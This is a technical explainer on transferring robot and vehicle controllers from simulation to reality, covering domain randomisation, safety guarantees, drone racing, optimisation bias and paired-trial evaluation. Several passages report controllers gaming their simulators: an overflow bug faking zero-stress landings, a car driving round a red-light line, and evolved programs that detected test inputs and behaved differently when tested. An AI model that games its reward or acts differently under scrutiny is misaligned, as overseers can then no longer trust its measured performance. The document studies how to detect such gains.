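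### Domain randomisation

Measurement leaves some uncertainty, and some conditions, such as the weather, change from day to day. Domain randomisation draws new simulator settings for each training episode, so the controller practises under many versions of the physics. If ξ stands for the settings, p for the distribution they come from and J_ξ(π) for the expected score of controller π under settings ξ, training looks for the controller that maximises

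E_{ξ∼p} [J_ξ(π)]

In practice, the program averages over thousands of simulated machines, each with its own settings. This takes no time on the real machine, but the controller later performs worse, by an amount that depends on how wide a range of settings the engineers choose.

Suppose a car rounds a bend with a stationary lorry 30 m ahead. The controller cannot sense friction, so it has to choose one approach speed for all conditions. The collision penalty is so high that it picks the fastest speed from which it could stop in time at every friction value used in training. The real road is wet, with a friction coefficient of 0.5, and the car could stop in time from 62 km/h.

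| Friction range in training | Speed chosen | Distance needed on the real road | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 73 km/h | 42 m | Hits the lorry at 39 km/h |
| 0.4 to 0.9 | 55 km/h | 24 m | Stops with 6 m to spare |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 28 km/h | 6 m | Stops with 24 m to spare, after driving at less than half the speed the road allows |

The controller crashes if the range of road conditions it trained on is too narrow to include those of the real road. Widening the range to include ice makes it drive as if every road might be icy.

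A wide range does not guarantee safety either, because training maximises the average score. Suppose the score is the speed in metres per second, minus 20 points for a collision, and friction is spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9. The highest average score now comes from driving at 42 km/h. At that speed the car cannot stop in time where friction is below 0.24, so the controller crashes in 17% of its training episodes. *SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) makes the same point about limits on the average penalty for collisions. The average across all the simulated roads can stay within the limit even if the real road is one of the dangerous ones.

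The method also assumes that reality resembles something inside the range. The proofs in *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) formally require the real environment to be one of the simulated ones. An effect that nobody modelled is outside the range. For example, the training for the controller from the middle row included a friction of 0.4 but no brake delay. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to engage, that controller needs 35 m to stop at a friction of 0.4 and hits the lorry at about 22 km/h.

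Running the controller in someone else's simulator is an easy way to find some of these omissions. The self-play driving system from Tartu needed variations in steering and acceleration during training before it would run in another simulator. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) reports this check for an obstacle-avoiding drone. In the training simulator, the drone's deepest intrusion into the safety zone around an obstacle averaged 0.1 mm. In a second simulator with more detailed physics and a separate flight controller, it averaged 18.8 mm over 100 flights, and the worst was 97 mm. A team could allow for such intrusions by enlarging the obstacles during training. The real drone then flew a tenth of the same test cases and had no intrusions, although it relied on an external camera system to track its position.

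### Dividing effort between measurement and variation

Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, tested whether engineers do better to measure more or to randomise more. Their target was a second simulator rather than real hardware. The task was to swing up a pendulum and balance it. The controller's designers assumed that the pendulum's mass and length were both 1.0, but the target pendulum had a mass of 2.0 and a length of 1.5.

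Rizvi and Tomar varied the number of test runs on the target pendulum, from 0 to 50, and the width of the randomisation, from none to 50% either side of the estimated mass and length. In each test run, random forces drove the pendulum and noisy sensors recorded its motion. The researchers trained a controller for each of the 25 combinations and repeated everything with ten random seeds, making 250 training runs. Scores were negative, and those closer to zero were better.

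Without measurement, the average score was between −717 and −771, whatever the width of the randomisation range. Five test runs raised it to about −420 and ten to −344, but another 40 brought it only to −337. With any real measurement, randomisation made things worse, and the widest range lowered the score by between 165 and 198 points. Rizvi and Tomar also tried randomising over the whole plausible range without measuring, so that training was certain to include pendulums like the target. The score was still only −749, because a single controller for every possible pendulum was mediocre on each of them.

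The measurements did not have to be very accurate. After 50 test runs, the combined error in mass and length had fallen only from 1.12 to 0.64, yet the controller performed about as well as any in the study. With half the sensor noise, about five runs were enough, and with twice the noise it took nearly 50.

The experiment tested whether randomisation still helps after measurement. It did not really force a choice between the two methods, because randomisation used no time on the target pendulum. The conditions favoured measurement because the two simulators used the same equations and differed only in two numbers, both of which the test runs could estimate. Rizvi and Tomar say their result is not evidence about machines with friction, delays or contact that the simulator leaves out.

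Tests on real hardware gave a different result. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede and colleagues (2025) measured two racing drones of different sizes and trained controllers with up to 30% variation around the measured values. Controllers trained without variation failed on the real drones. Training with more variation made controllers more robust but slower. Both studies support measuring first, but they differ on what to do next, probably because a real drone has errors that measuring its parameters can't remove.

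*Physical AI* (2026), a different survey with the same main title, describes a way to set the width of each range without guessing. The method starts from measured values and widens or narrows each range according to how well the controller performs at the range's edges. This finds the widest range the controller can handle, but only tests on the real machine can show whether the machine lies inside it.

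### Estimating conditions while running

The controller that trained on ice drives at 28 km/h because it cannot distinguish ice from wet tarmac. Online adaptation would let it do so by giving it a short history of its commands and the car's responses, which part of its network uses to estimate the current conditions. A simulator suits this training because it provides the true friction in every episode. After training, the network's parameters stay fixed, and only the estimate changes as the car drives.

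*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) combines such an estimate with an adjustable level of risk, so the controller doesn't always have to drive as if it faced the worst case.

A network that estimates road conditions from recent driving may not have the information it needs. If the car brakes gently, at 2 m/s², the response shows only that the friction coefficient is at least 0.2. To find the actual limit, the controller has to brake hard enough to reach it. Conditions can also change faster than the estimate, as when a car drives from wet tarmac onto ice. The network has learned to recognise only the kinds of variation it was trained on, so it may mistake a failing brake for a slippery road and respond to the wrong problem.

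### Learning on the real machine

Fine-tuning continues the training on real hardware, where every effect is present, including those nobody has modelled. It is the most direct remedy but also the most expensive, because each attempt takes real time and may end in a crash. *Protective Policy Transfer* noted in 2020 that existing fine-tuning methods did not account for the robot's safety during these trials.

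*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) uses a cautious controller, trained beforehand in a simulator or on old recordings, as a fallback while another controller learns on the real machine. The learning controller tries promising actions, and the cautious one takes over when a model's pessimistic prediction of the machine's behavior looks unsafe. The paper proves that the machine stays safe throughout learning and also reports tests on hardware. The fallback must itself be safe on the real machine, so a team still has to transfer at least one controller successfully before the learning starts.

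*Simulation Priors for Rapid Adaptation in Model-Based RL for Autonomous Racing* (2026) trained a world model in simulation, then fine-tuned it on a full-size race car as the car drove. Starting from the simulator made adaptation faster and safer, even though the simulator was imperfect. Some early runs failed because there was too little real data to correct the model, and the car could still exceed its safety limits while adapting. The tests covered one track and one surface, without opponents.

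Developers can also train a controller on real data from the start. The *Physical AI* survey describes a project that combined human demonstrations on real robots with simulated data. Average success on six real tasks, using a robot arm and a humanoid, rose from 45% to 83%. That is a large gain, but a robot that fails about one attempt in six is still far from reliable.

### What the safety guarantees assume

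A controller can keep its success rate on real hardware and still become unsafe. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) gives the example of a robot arm that puts objects in the right place while pressing harder than its force limit allows. Several recent methods are therefore designed to guarantee a limit on harm rather than a high score.

SPiDR starts from domain randomisation. As and colleagues prove that the real cost of a controller, meaning its expected discounted total of harmful events, is no greater than

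average simulated cost + average of [γL/(1 − γ) × D]

D measures how far the real machine's next state may be from the simulated one, and L measures how sharply future costs change with the state. If the sum stays under the limit, the real cost does too. Neither D nor L is known without real data. SPiDR replaces the second term with a penalty. To calculate it, SPiDR simulates each action under several settings and multiplies the variance of the predicted next states by a constant λ. Hard braking gets a large penalty because its results differ greatly between ice and dry tarmac, while gentle driving gets a small one because its results are similar on both.

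The guarantee requires a penalty at least as large as the error it stands for, so λ must be large enough and the real machine reasonably close to the simulated ones. Some controller must also be able to meet the stricter limit. Disagreement between the simulated versions cannot reveal an effect that all of them lack. For example, if the real machine has a brake delay and none of the simulated versions includes it, their predictions can agree and all be wrong. In tests reported by As and colleagues, SPiDR kept two real robots within their limits, where ordinary domain randomisation often did not.

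Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, offer a guarantee that holds however bad the simulator is. Their method, Dejavu, requires a safe controller already running in the real environment. Engineers train a replacement in the simulator. Before deploying it, they use the old controller's recordings to estimate how the replacement would perform in the real environment.

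The estimate reweights the old controller's recorded actions. Suppose the old controller enters a four-second gap in 20% of its turns and crashes in 1% of those, for a rate of 2 crashes per 1,000 turns. The new controller would enter such a gap in only 10% of turns. Each recorded entry therefore counts for 10/20, or half, and the estimated rate is 1 crash per 1,000 turns. Over a longer run, the weight is the product of these ratios for every action so far.

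Dejavu then uses an imaginary bet to find an upper limit on the true average cost. For each proposed average m, a gambler bets that costs will be lower. Each run multiplies the gambler's capital by 1 + λ(m − Y), where Y is the observed cost, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and λ is now the size of the bet. If m were the true average, the capital would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. Once the capital reaches that level, Dejavu rules out m and everything above it. The 5% bound holds for any number of runs, so engineers can check the limit after each batch of recordings and stop as soon as it is low enough.

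The proof rests on four assumptions:

- The cost of a single step has a known maximum.
- The weights never exceed a known cap.
- Nobody trained or chose the new controller using the current controller's real recordings or test results.
- The first controller in the sequence is safe.

The cap on the weights is the hardest requirement to satisfy. If the new controller's action is 1.1 times as likely as the old one's at each of 100 steps, the weight reaches almost 14,000. Dejavu cuts off any weight above the cap, which makes the estimated cost too low, and the guarantee no longer holds. Tangri and Calliess provide a check for this, since the average weight should be 1 and falls below 1 when the cap takes effect. To stay under the cap, the new controller has to behave much like the old one. There are also no recordings to reweight for actions the old controller never took, so Dejavu is least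 able to approve a radically different controller, even a good one.

The guarantee also covers a sequence of replacements. If the team accepts a 5% chance of ever deploying an unsafe controller, the simplest scheme allows 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second, 0.42% for the third and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. Dejavu improves on this by adding a successful test's allowance to that of the next test. A controller counts as safe if its average cost is below a chosen limit, so a machine with a safe controller can still crash. The guarantee also assumes that the environment stays the same, so a test on recordings from summer does not show that a controller is safe in winter.

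Another approach is to let the controller stop the machine when its training may no longer apply. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) study controllers that imitate an expert and then enter an environment whose physics may have changed in any way. Their method keeps a small set of alternative controllers that fit the training data equally well, and stops the machine as soon as one of them would act differently. They prove that the controller seldom stops in the original environment and, until it stops, does little worse than the expert in the new one. The method needs recordings of the expert in the new environment, but these need not include the expert's actions. The guarantee doesn't cover what happens after the stop, so the method suits a robot arm that can safely freeze better than a car, which could cause a crash by stopping in the fast lane of a motorway.

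Proofs of this kind often describe an idealized version of the procedure engineers run. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tested its method on humanoid and flying robots, acknowledges that its experiments did not meet some of the conditions in its theorems, including the required number of trial runs. The robots were safer in practice than the theorems guarantee, but the theorems can't explain that result because their conditions were not met.

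### Swift and the racing drones that followed

Drone racing is a demanding test of transfer because small errors at high speed can cause a crash. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that raced three human champions using only its onboard camera, motion sensors and computer. One network found the gates in the camera image. Another, trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, set the drone's thrust and rate of turn based on its estimated position and speed.

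Swift's first round of training took about 50 minutes on one workstation. The team then flew the controller on the real drone for about 50 seconds while external cameras recorded its true position. They compared the recordings with the simulator to build two residual models. One covered errors in the drone's estimate of its own position, which drifted as it flew, and the other covered differences between how the real and simulated drones moved. The team added both models to the simulator and trained the controller further. Swift used very little real data, but the data came from the same drone on the same track, flying much as it would in the race.

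Each race was against one human pilot, over three laps of a 75-metre course with seven gates. The pilots had a week to practise on the course.

| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |

Swift won 15 of the 25 races and set the fastest time, half a second faster than the best human time. Of its ten losses, four followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and in the other two it was slower. It lost about one race in six by hitting a gate, on a course it had trained for. That is good enough to win at racing, where speed is worth some crashes, but it would be a terrible record for a delivery drone. Swift had not learned to recover after a crash, as human pilots sometimes can. Its vision system also depended on the course looking as it had during training, so a change in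 the light could make it fail.

In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology won an international competition for autonomous drones in Abu Dhabi and then beat three human world champions in a knockout contest. *MonoRace* (2026), the Delft team's paper, reports that the drone reached 100 km/h using a single forward-facing camera. Its network sent commands straight to the motors 500 times a second, whereas Swift's network sent its commands through a conventional flight controller. The team had no external cameras to record the drone's true position, so they corrected its camera settings from its own flight recordings, using the known shape of the gates as a reference. The drone kept flying through interference in the camera image and turns too violent for its motion sensors to measure.

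## Finding gains that exist only in the simulator

A controller's failure rate can drop in the simulator while staying the same on a real machine. One cause is simulator exploitation, in which the controller uses errors or gaps in the simulator or its reward. People can often see this by watching the controller. Another cause, optimisation bias, is harder to spot because the controller may do nothing strange in any run. It arises because engineers usually train many controllers and keep the one with the best score, which tends to be one whose failures the simulator undercounts.

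### Controllers that use the simulator's errors

Researchers have run into simulator exploitation since at least the 1990s. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of surprising results from evolutionary search. In one, from 1997, Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the software sets the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. Candidate programs scored well if they put little stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot.

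Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They produced a force too large for the computer to store, so the stored number rolled over to zero, as a car's mileage counter does when it passes its highest reading. The simulator then recorded a landing with no stress.

In another account, a simulator of soft robots saved computing time by taking longer time steps when a robot's body had fewer cells. The evolved robots shrank to a few cells, and the steps became so long that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected contact. The simulator then pushed the cells out, which added energy that made the robots drift across the ground. The researchers had to change the contact physics, the minimum body size and the step length to stop this. Lehman and colleagues picked the most striking of 90 submissions, so their collection is not evidence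 of how often such exploits occur.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, by Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen of the University of Tartu, reports that early controllers took sharp bends at impossible speeds because the driving simulator set no limit on tyre grip. On a bend with a radius of 15 m and a friction coefficient μ of 0.7, a real car starts to slide at √(μgr), or about 37 km/h. Without that limit, a controller that takes the bend at 60 km/h reaches its destination sooner. The Tartu team added a friction coefficient that varied from 0.7 to 1.3, so that a car entering a bend too fast ran wide. This stopped the impossible speeds, but a wet road with a coefficient of 0.5 is outside the range.

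### Why the best score is usually too good

Suppose engineers train 100 controllers, each of which would fail in 10% of real runs. The simulator gives each controller a slightly wrong failure rate. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so about two-thirds of the controllers show a rate between 8% and 12%. The engineers keep the controller with the lowest simulated rate.

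The simulated rate of each controller is 10 + 2z, where z is a random draw from the standard bell curve. The lowest of 100 such draws is −2.51 on average, so the winner is expected to show a failure rate of

10 − 2 × 2.51 ≈ 5.0%

Failures seem to have halved, but the engineers would have done just as well by picking a controller at random. This false improvement grows with the number of controllers they compare.

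| Controllers compared | Expected lowest draw | Winner's simulated failure rate | Winner's real failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.0% | 10% |
| 10 | −1.54 | 6.9% | 10% |
| 100 | −2.51 | 5.0% | 10% |
| 1,000 | −3.24 | 3.5% | 10% |

More simulated runs do not solve this. With 1,000 runs per controller, chance would move a 10% failure rate by about 1 point, and a million runs would cut that to 0.03 points. But the 2-point error in the example comes from differences between the simulator and the real world, so it stays the same however many runs the engineers add.

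The example is simplified in several ways. Real controllers differ in quality, so choosing the best scorer usually brings some real improvement. If the true failure rates also follow a bell curve, with standard deviation τ, and the simulator's errors have standard deviation σ, the expected real share of the winner's apparent gain is

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

With τ = 1 and σ = 2, the best-scoring of 100 candidates fails 4.4% of the time in the simulator and 8.9% of the time in reality. With τ = 2 and the same σ, those rates are 2.9% and 6.5%.

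The errors are also unlikely to be independent, since controllers trained in the same simulator tend to behave similarly. An error that affects all of them equally shifts every score by the same amount and does not change which controller scores best. If many of the 100 controllers are near-copies, the winner is the best of fewer independent draws, so the bias is smaller. A bell curve also allows failure rates below zero, so the calculation becomes unreliable when the rates are very low or there are very many controllers.

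Optimisation bias can also build up within a single training run, without a list of candidates to choose from, because each of thousands of updates moves the network towards whatever scored better in the simulator.

### A stopping rule for training

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the mathematics of this bias for domain randomisation. Training cannot cover every possible combination of simulator settings, so it uses a sample of n settings, ξ₁ to ξₙ. A controller with parameters θ then has an average score of

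Ĵₙ(θ) = (1/n) Σ J(θ, ξᵢ)

This is an estimate of J(θ), the controller's average score over the whole range of settings. Muratore and colleagues define the simulation optimisation bias as

b = E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ)

The first term is the best score that training can find on n sampled settings, averaged over all the samples it might have drawn. The second is the best score that any controller can achieve over the whole range. The bias is never negative, because the controller that is best over the whole range can't beat the top score on any sample, and its scores across samples average out to the second term. The bias shrinks as n grows, because a controller is less likely to suit 1,000 settings by luck than to suit ten.

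Nobody can calculate b exactly, since that would take infinitely many settings. Muratore and colleagues instead estimate the optimality gap, which is how far a controller falls short of the best possible one over the whole range. Their procedure, SPOTA, goes as follows:

1. Train a candidate controller on a random sample of settings.
2. Draw several new samples. For each one, continue training a copy of the candidate on the new settings, which produces a reference controller.
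3. Run the candidate and each reference controller in the reference's own settings, with identical starting positions and sensor noise. Record how much better the reference scores.
4. Calculate an upper confidence limit for the average difference. If it is below a chosen threshold, stop and keep the candidate. Otherwise, start again with larger samples.

For example, if a candidate scores 900 on new settings where the reference controllers average 990, retraining gained 90 points, and the candidate was probably fitted too closely to its own sample. If retraining gained only 5 points, the candidate has little left to learn from new settings. The reference controllers have an advantage because they trained on the settings used in the test, so if they trained well, the comparison overstates the gap on average.

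Muratore and colleagues tested the resulting controllers on two real machines, one that had to keep a ball in the centre of a tilting plate and one that had to balance a pole on a moving cart. Controllers trained on a single setting solved both tasks in simulation but failed in 38 of 40 trials with the real ball and all 10 with the real pole. Those trained with domain randomisation mostly worked. This is good evidence for randomisation but little evidence for or against the stopping rule, because a rival randomised method without the rule also mostly worked.

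SPOTA takes a lot of computation because every round trains several reference controllers as well as the candidate. If the reference controllers train badly, the gap looks smaller than it is. SPOTA also assumes, like domain randomisation, that the real machine lies within the simulated range. Every controller did worse on the real cart than in simulation, and Muratore and colleagues suspected a worn plastic gear that the simulator did not model.

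### What the Tartu team found in a second simulator

The Tartu team wants to drive a real car in its own city. It trained two networks by self-play on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes, using rewards modelled on Gigaflow's. One network used the Deep Sets design and the other a Transformer, the design behind most language models. The team then tested both in CARLA, which has different roads, physics and traffic. CARLA scores run from 0 to 100 and combine the share of the route completed with a penalty for collisions and broken rules.

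| CARLA routes | Tartu, Deep Sets | Tartu, Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 testing routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| LAV | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| Longest6 | 18 | 23 | 92 |

Some of the gap comes from differences in training and network size rather than from false gains. Gigaflow trained on CARLA's own maps, its network is about ten times larger, and it trained for 9,500 simulated years, compared with 57 for the Tartu Transformer and 630 for Deep Sets. Collisions explain little of the gap, because the Transformer hit vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did. The Transformer also completed 84% of the distance on the testing routes, and most of the points it lost there came from penalties, especially for red lights.

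The team watched recordings of 110 red-light violations. In about 84% of them, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. The training simulator penalises a car only if it touches the line while the light is red. CARLA also counts a violation if the car is over the line but not yet fully inside the junction when the light changes. The team suspects that this difference explains these cases, but no experiment has confirmed this.

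The other 16%, or about 18 violations, happened because the controller exploited the simulator. The training simulator represents a red light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction. The line doesn't extend across the oncoming lane, so the controller pulled into that lane, drove round the line and went through the red light without a penalty.

Both simulators' totals were therefore misleading. The training simulator counted none of these 110 cases as violations, including the dangerous ones. CARLA's total implied that the controller ran red lights about six times as often as the recordings showed. Gigaflow's controller committed very few red-light violations in CARLA, even though Gigaflow's lights and rewards worked in much the same way, as far as the Tartu team could tell. If they did, one training run can produce a controller that exploits a loophole while a similar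 run does not, so finding no such problem in one version of a controller is weak evidence that the next version will be free of it.

Stop signs were a different problem, because the team had left the rule out on purpose. Its map does not distinguish stop signs from give-way signs, which are much more common in Tartu, and the reward has no penalty for crossing either. The team watched 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA:

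- In 62%, the car had no one to give way to.
- In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign.
- In 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

The team also built 63 scenes in which two copies of the controller approached a junction on a collision course, one on the main road and the other behind a stop line. None of them crashed, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road. When the team hid the stop lines from the controller, the outcome changed in only one scene. The copies avoided every collision without using the line, but a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

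The controllers could drive in CARLA only after training with small variations in steering and acceleration. The team multiplied every command by hidden factors between 0.9 and 1.1, so the car might turn up to 10% more or less than the controller intended. Controllers trained without this variation steered too much or too little in CARLA because they had learned in a simulator where a command always had the same effect.

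### Exploiting a learned world model

When a controller scores well in a physics simulator, engineers can read the simulator's code to find out why. They can't do this with a learned world model, whose errors depend on the recordings it was trained on. Most robot recordings show successful attempts, because developers collect them as examples for robots to copy and often discard the failures. A world model trained on these recordings may predict success whatever the robot does.

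*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models wrongly predict success by altering successful actions so that they should fail, for example by making the robot grip too weakly or let go too early. The paper calls this error optimism bias and found it to be pervasive across the 12 model configurations tested. The realism of a model's video was a poor guide to whether it followed the robot's actions, and larger models were not reliably better at following them.

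In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the altered actions to confirm which ones failed. In one group of simulated tasks, a released world model rated 79% of 484 confirmed failures as successes. Across four groups, this rate averaged about 50%, but only because the model predicted failure for nearly every run in one group, including 99.7% of the successful ones. Overall, the model distinguished successes from failures no better than chance.

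Xu and colleagues then retrained the model on confirmed failures as well as successes. The share of failures in the first group that were rated as successes fell to between 30% and 43% over four training runs. In the run they examined most closely, the share of successes rated as failures also rose, from 31% to 38%, compared with a model given the same amount of extra training on the original data. A developer who counts only false successes could mistake a model that predicts failure more often for a more accurate one.

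These tests measured predictions but did not train a controller to exploit them. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains why training would tend to produce a controller that does. Suppose the model predicts a successful grasp when the real gripper would miss the object. Reinforcement learning makes the actions that led to the predicted grasp more likely, just as it would after a real success. As the controller changes, it also tries actions that are rarer in the recordings, and the model's errors compound over long tasks.

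Jiang and colleagues start some imagined runs near the difficult part of a task, such as the moment of grasping, so errors have less time to build up. They also update the world model once with recordings of the improved controller. On a set of long tasks, an earlier method left the success rate at 13.8%, while theirs raised it to 35.8%. That comparison used a physics simulator in place of the real world.

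A mathematical result suggests that no amount of repair will remove the problem completely. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if there are two controllers, A and B, for which

J_real(A) > J_real(B) but J_sim(B) > J_sim(A)

In such a pair, the model gives the higher score to the controller that is worse in reality. The paper proves that these pairs are essentially unavoidable when the set of possible controllers is large, unless the model ranks all controllers in their true order or gives them all the same score. The proof also covers handwritten simulators. But it shows only that a misranked pair exists. Training may never come across it, and the difference in real performance may be tiny. For a looser definition of exploitation, the paper also derives how far ahead a controller can safely plan.

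Measurements so far suggest that exploitation is not always severe. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several ways of searching a world model for a good plan. All of them overestimated their reward, by about 2.1 points when planning 10 steps ahead and 2.5 when planning 30. The excess was similar for methods that try random plans and for one that follows the model's gradients towards higher predicted reward, although the gradient method might be expected to exploit the model's errors most. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual reward on one simulated balancing task, and suggests that short predictions and replanning at every step kept the errors from mattering.

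Training in an imperfect world model can also produce real gains. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports that average success on four real-robot tasks rose from 43.4% to 75.1% after reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model. In *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), Liu, Bai and colleagues used a world model whose predicted rewards matched the true outcome in 76% to 94% of test samples, depending on the task. They added recordings of each improved controller to the world model's training data. After two rounds, success on two real tasks rose by 36.7 and 26.6 percentage points.

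The quality of the world model still matters. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) trained the same initial controllers with the same procedure in two world models. Controllers trained in the model that followed actions more closely succeeded 12 to 24 percentage points more often on four real tasks. Each success rate came from 25 trials, so a 12-point difference is only three trials, but the difference was in the same direction on all four tasks. *HaWMPO* (2026) estimates how reliable each imagined run is and gives doubtful runs less weight, to limit the damage from a poor model. Its estimates depend on hand-chosen signs of error, such as inconsistent depth, so they can miss other kinds of error.

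### Checking a controller for false gains

Watching recordings is a good first step because it needs no new software and can show why a score is high. Recordings of failures reveal mismatched definitions, like those behind most of the Tartu red-light violations. Recordings of successes matter at least as much, because runs that successfully exploit the simulator are counted among them. If a controller uses a trick in 10% of its successful runs, watching 29 of those runs, chosen at random, gives a 95% chance of seeing the trick at least once. If it uses the trick in 1% of them, the same chance requires watching 299.

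Reviewers are more likely to catch false gains if they also pick out the runs with the highest scores, speeds and forces. A sudden jump in the score deserves the same attention, as Feldt's near-perfect landings did. But people cannot see optimisation bias or a friction coefficient that is slightly too high by watching runs. A learned world model may also produce a convincing video of a success that would not have happened, so someone has to run the same actions outside the model.

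The next check is to change the simulator's settings one at a time and plot the score against each. Muratore and colleagues did this for quantities such as friction, the ball's mass and the delay before commands take effect, with 360 simulated runs at each value. If the score collapses when friction moves slightly from its training value, the controller depends on knowing friction more precisely than the engineers probably do. The simulator's time step is worth varying too, because an exploit like the vibrating robots' should disappear with shorter steps. Removing an input, as the Tartu team did with stop lines, shows whether the controller uses it.

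This check misses any exploit that works at every setting. For example, the gap beside the Tartu stop line is just as wide on a wet road as on a dry one. The check also misses effects the simulator has no setting for, and problems that appear only when several settings change together.

A second simulator, written by other people, can catch some of these false gains. CARLA exposed the drive round the stop line because it detects red-light violations differently. The score can also fall when the original gain was real, because the new simulator may define failures differently, contain unfamiliar roads or have errors of its own. The team therefore has to go back to the recordings to find out what changed. Agreement between two simulators is weak evidence where both make the same simplification, such as road users who always notice the car in front.

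To measure optimisation bias, the team must reserve a simulator that it does not use to train, tune or choose the controller. In the example of the 100 controllers, the winner's measured failure rate was 5%. If the reserved simulator's errors are unrelated to those of the first, the winner's failure rate there should be about 10%, and the false gain disappears. If the two sets of errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.5, the rate should be about 7.5%, and half of the false gain remains. Reserving some settings or maps within the same simulator takes less work, but their errors will usually be more closely related to those the controller was optimised against.

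The reserved simulator is useful only as long as the team doesn't use its results to choose a controller. If the team tests ten equally good finalists there and reports the best result, the expected reported rate falls from 10% to 6.9%, as in the table above. Automated training can also make a test less useful by selecting on its results. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Charles Ofria tried to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He ran each mutant in a separate test and deleted any that copied faster than its parent.

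Copying rates rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria then varied the inputs, but the programs evolved to use their faster methods only some of the time, so some passed the test by chance. He finally solved the problem by monitoring the programs continuously in their normal environment and deleting any that copied themselves faster than their ancestors.

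A controller can pass all of these checks and still depend on an error that every simulator shares, such as a missing brake delay. To detect this, the team has to run paired trials, testing the same controller on the same task in the simulator and on the real machine.

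## Testing whether simulated results predict real ones

A single paired trial shows very little, since either the simulated or the real attempt may have gone well or badly by chance. A few hundred pairs can show whether the simulator ranks controllers correctly, how far its failure rates are from the real ones, and sometimes why the two differ.

### Running a paired-trial study

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) was an early study of this kind. It tested whether Habitat, a simulator of building interiors, predicted how well a small wheeled robot would find its way to a given spot in a real room.

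The controllers in such a study should differ in quality so that researchers can test whether the simulator distinguishes good ones from bad. Kadian and colleagues trained nine controllers, varying the simulator settings during training. Some controllers used a depth camera, some a colour camera, and some depth estimated from colour images.

The simulated and real tasks also have to match. The team arranged cardboard boxes in three layouts in a room of 6.5 by 10 metres, scanned each layout with a 3D camera and loaded the scans into Habitat. The robot had the same starting points, headings and goals in both versions of the room, and ran the same code. Deleting just 5% of the triangles that made up the scanned surfaces reduced the correlation between simulated and real results by 23%.

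The team also needs to define failure before anyone sees a result, or it may judge borderline runs by the outcome it hopes for. Here a run succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 cm of its goal in at most 200 steps. Position estimates from the robot's wheel and motion sensors were off by about 40 cm, twice the 20 cm limit, so the team fitted a laser scanner that cut the error to about 7 cm.

Each controller then drove five routes three times each in every layout, which made 405 real runs and 405 simulated ones. At about six minutes each, the real runs took 40.5 hours, and safety rules required a person to watch them. The simulated runs took less than a minute.

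### Measuring the agreement

The last step is to compare the two sets of results. Let Sᵢ be the simulated success rate of controller i and Rᵢ its real success rate. Four measures are common:

- The correlation, r, is Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / √[Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)² Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)²], where S̄ and R̄ are the averages. It is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and about 0 if the simulated rate is no guide to the real one.
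- The rank correlation is the same calculation with each controller's rank in place of its success rate.
- The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how costly the ranking errors are. For each controller, it takes all the others that the simulator places on the wrong side of it and finds the largest real difference in success rate. It then averages these differences over all controllers.
- The average absolute error is the mean of |Sᵢ − Rᵢ|.

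These measures can disagree. Suppose four controllers have the real failure rates below, and a team tests them in two simulators.

| | Real | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A fails | 40% | 4% | 38% |
| Controller B fails | 20% | 2% | 22% |
| Controller C fails | 10% | 1% | 6% |
| Controller D fails | 5% | 0.5% | 8% |
| Correlation | | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Rank correlation | | 1.00 | 0.80 |
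| MMRV | | 0 | 0.025 |
| Average absolute error | | 16.9 points | 2.8 points |

Simulator X ranks the controllers perfectly but predicts only a tenth of each one's real failure rate. An engineer could use it to pick the best controller, but would be badly misled about whether that controller is safe enough. Simulator Y's predictions are much closer to the real rates, yet they would lead the engineer to choose C, which fails twice as often as D. The correlation between Y's predictions and the real rates is still 0.98, mainly because A's failure rate is so much higher than the others that it dominates the calculation.

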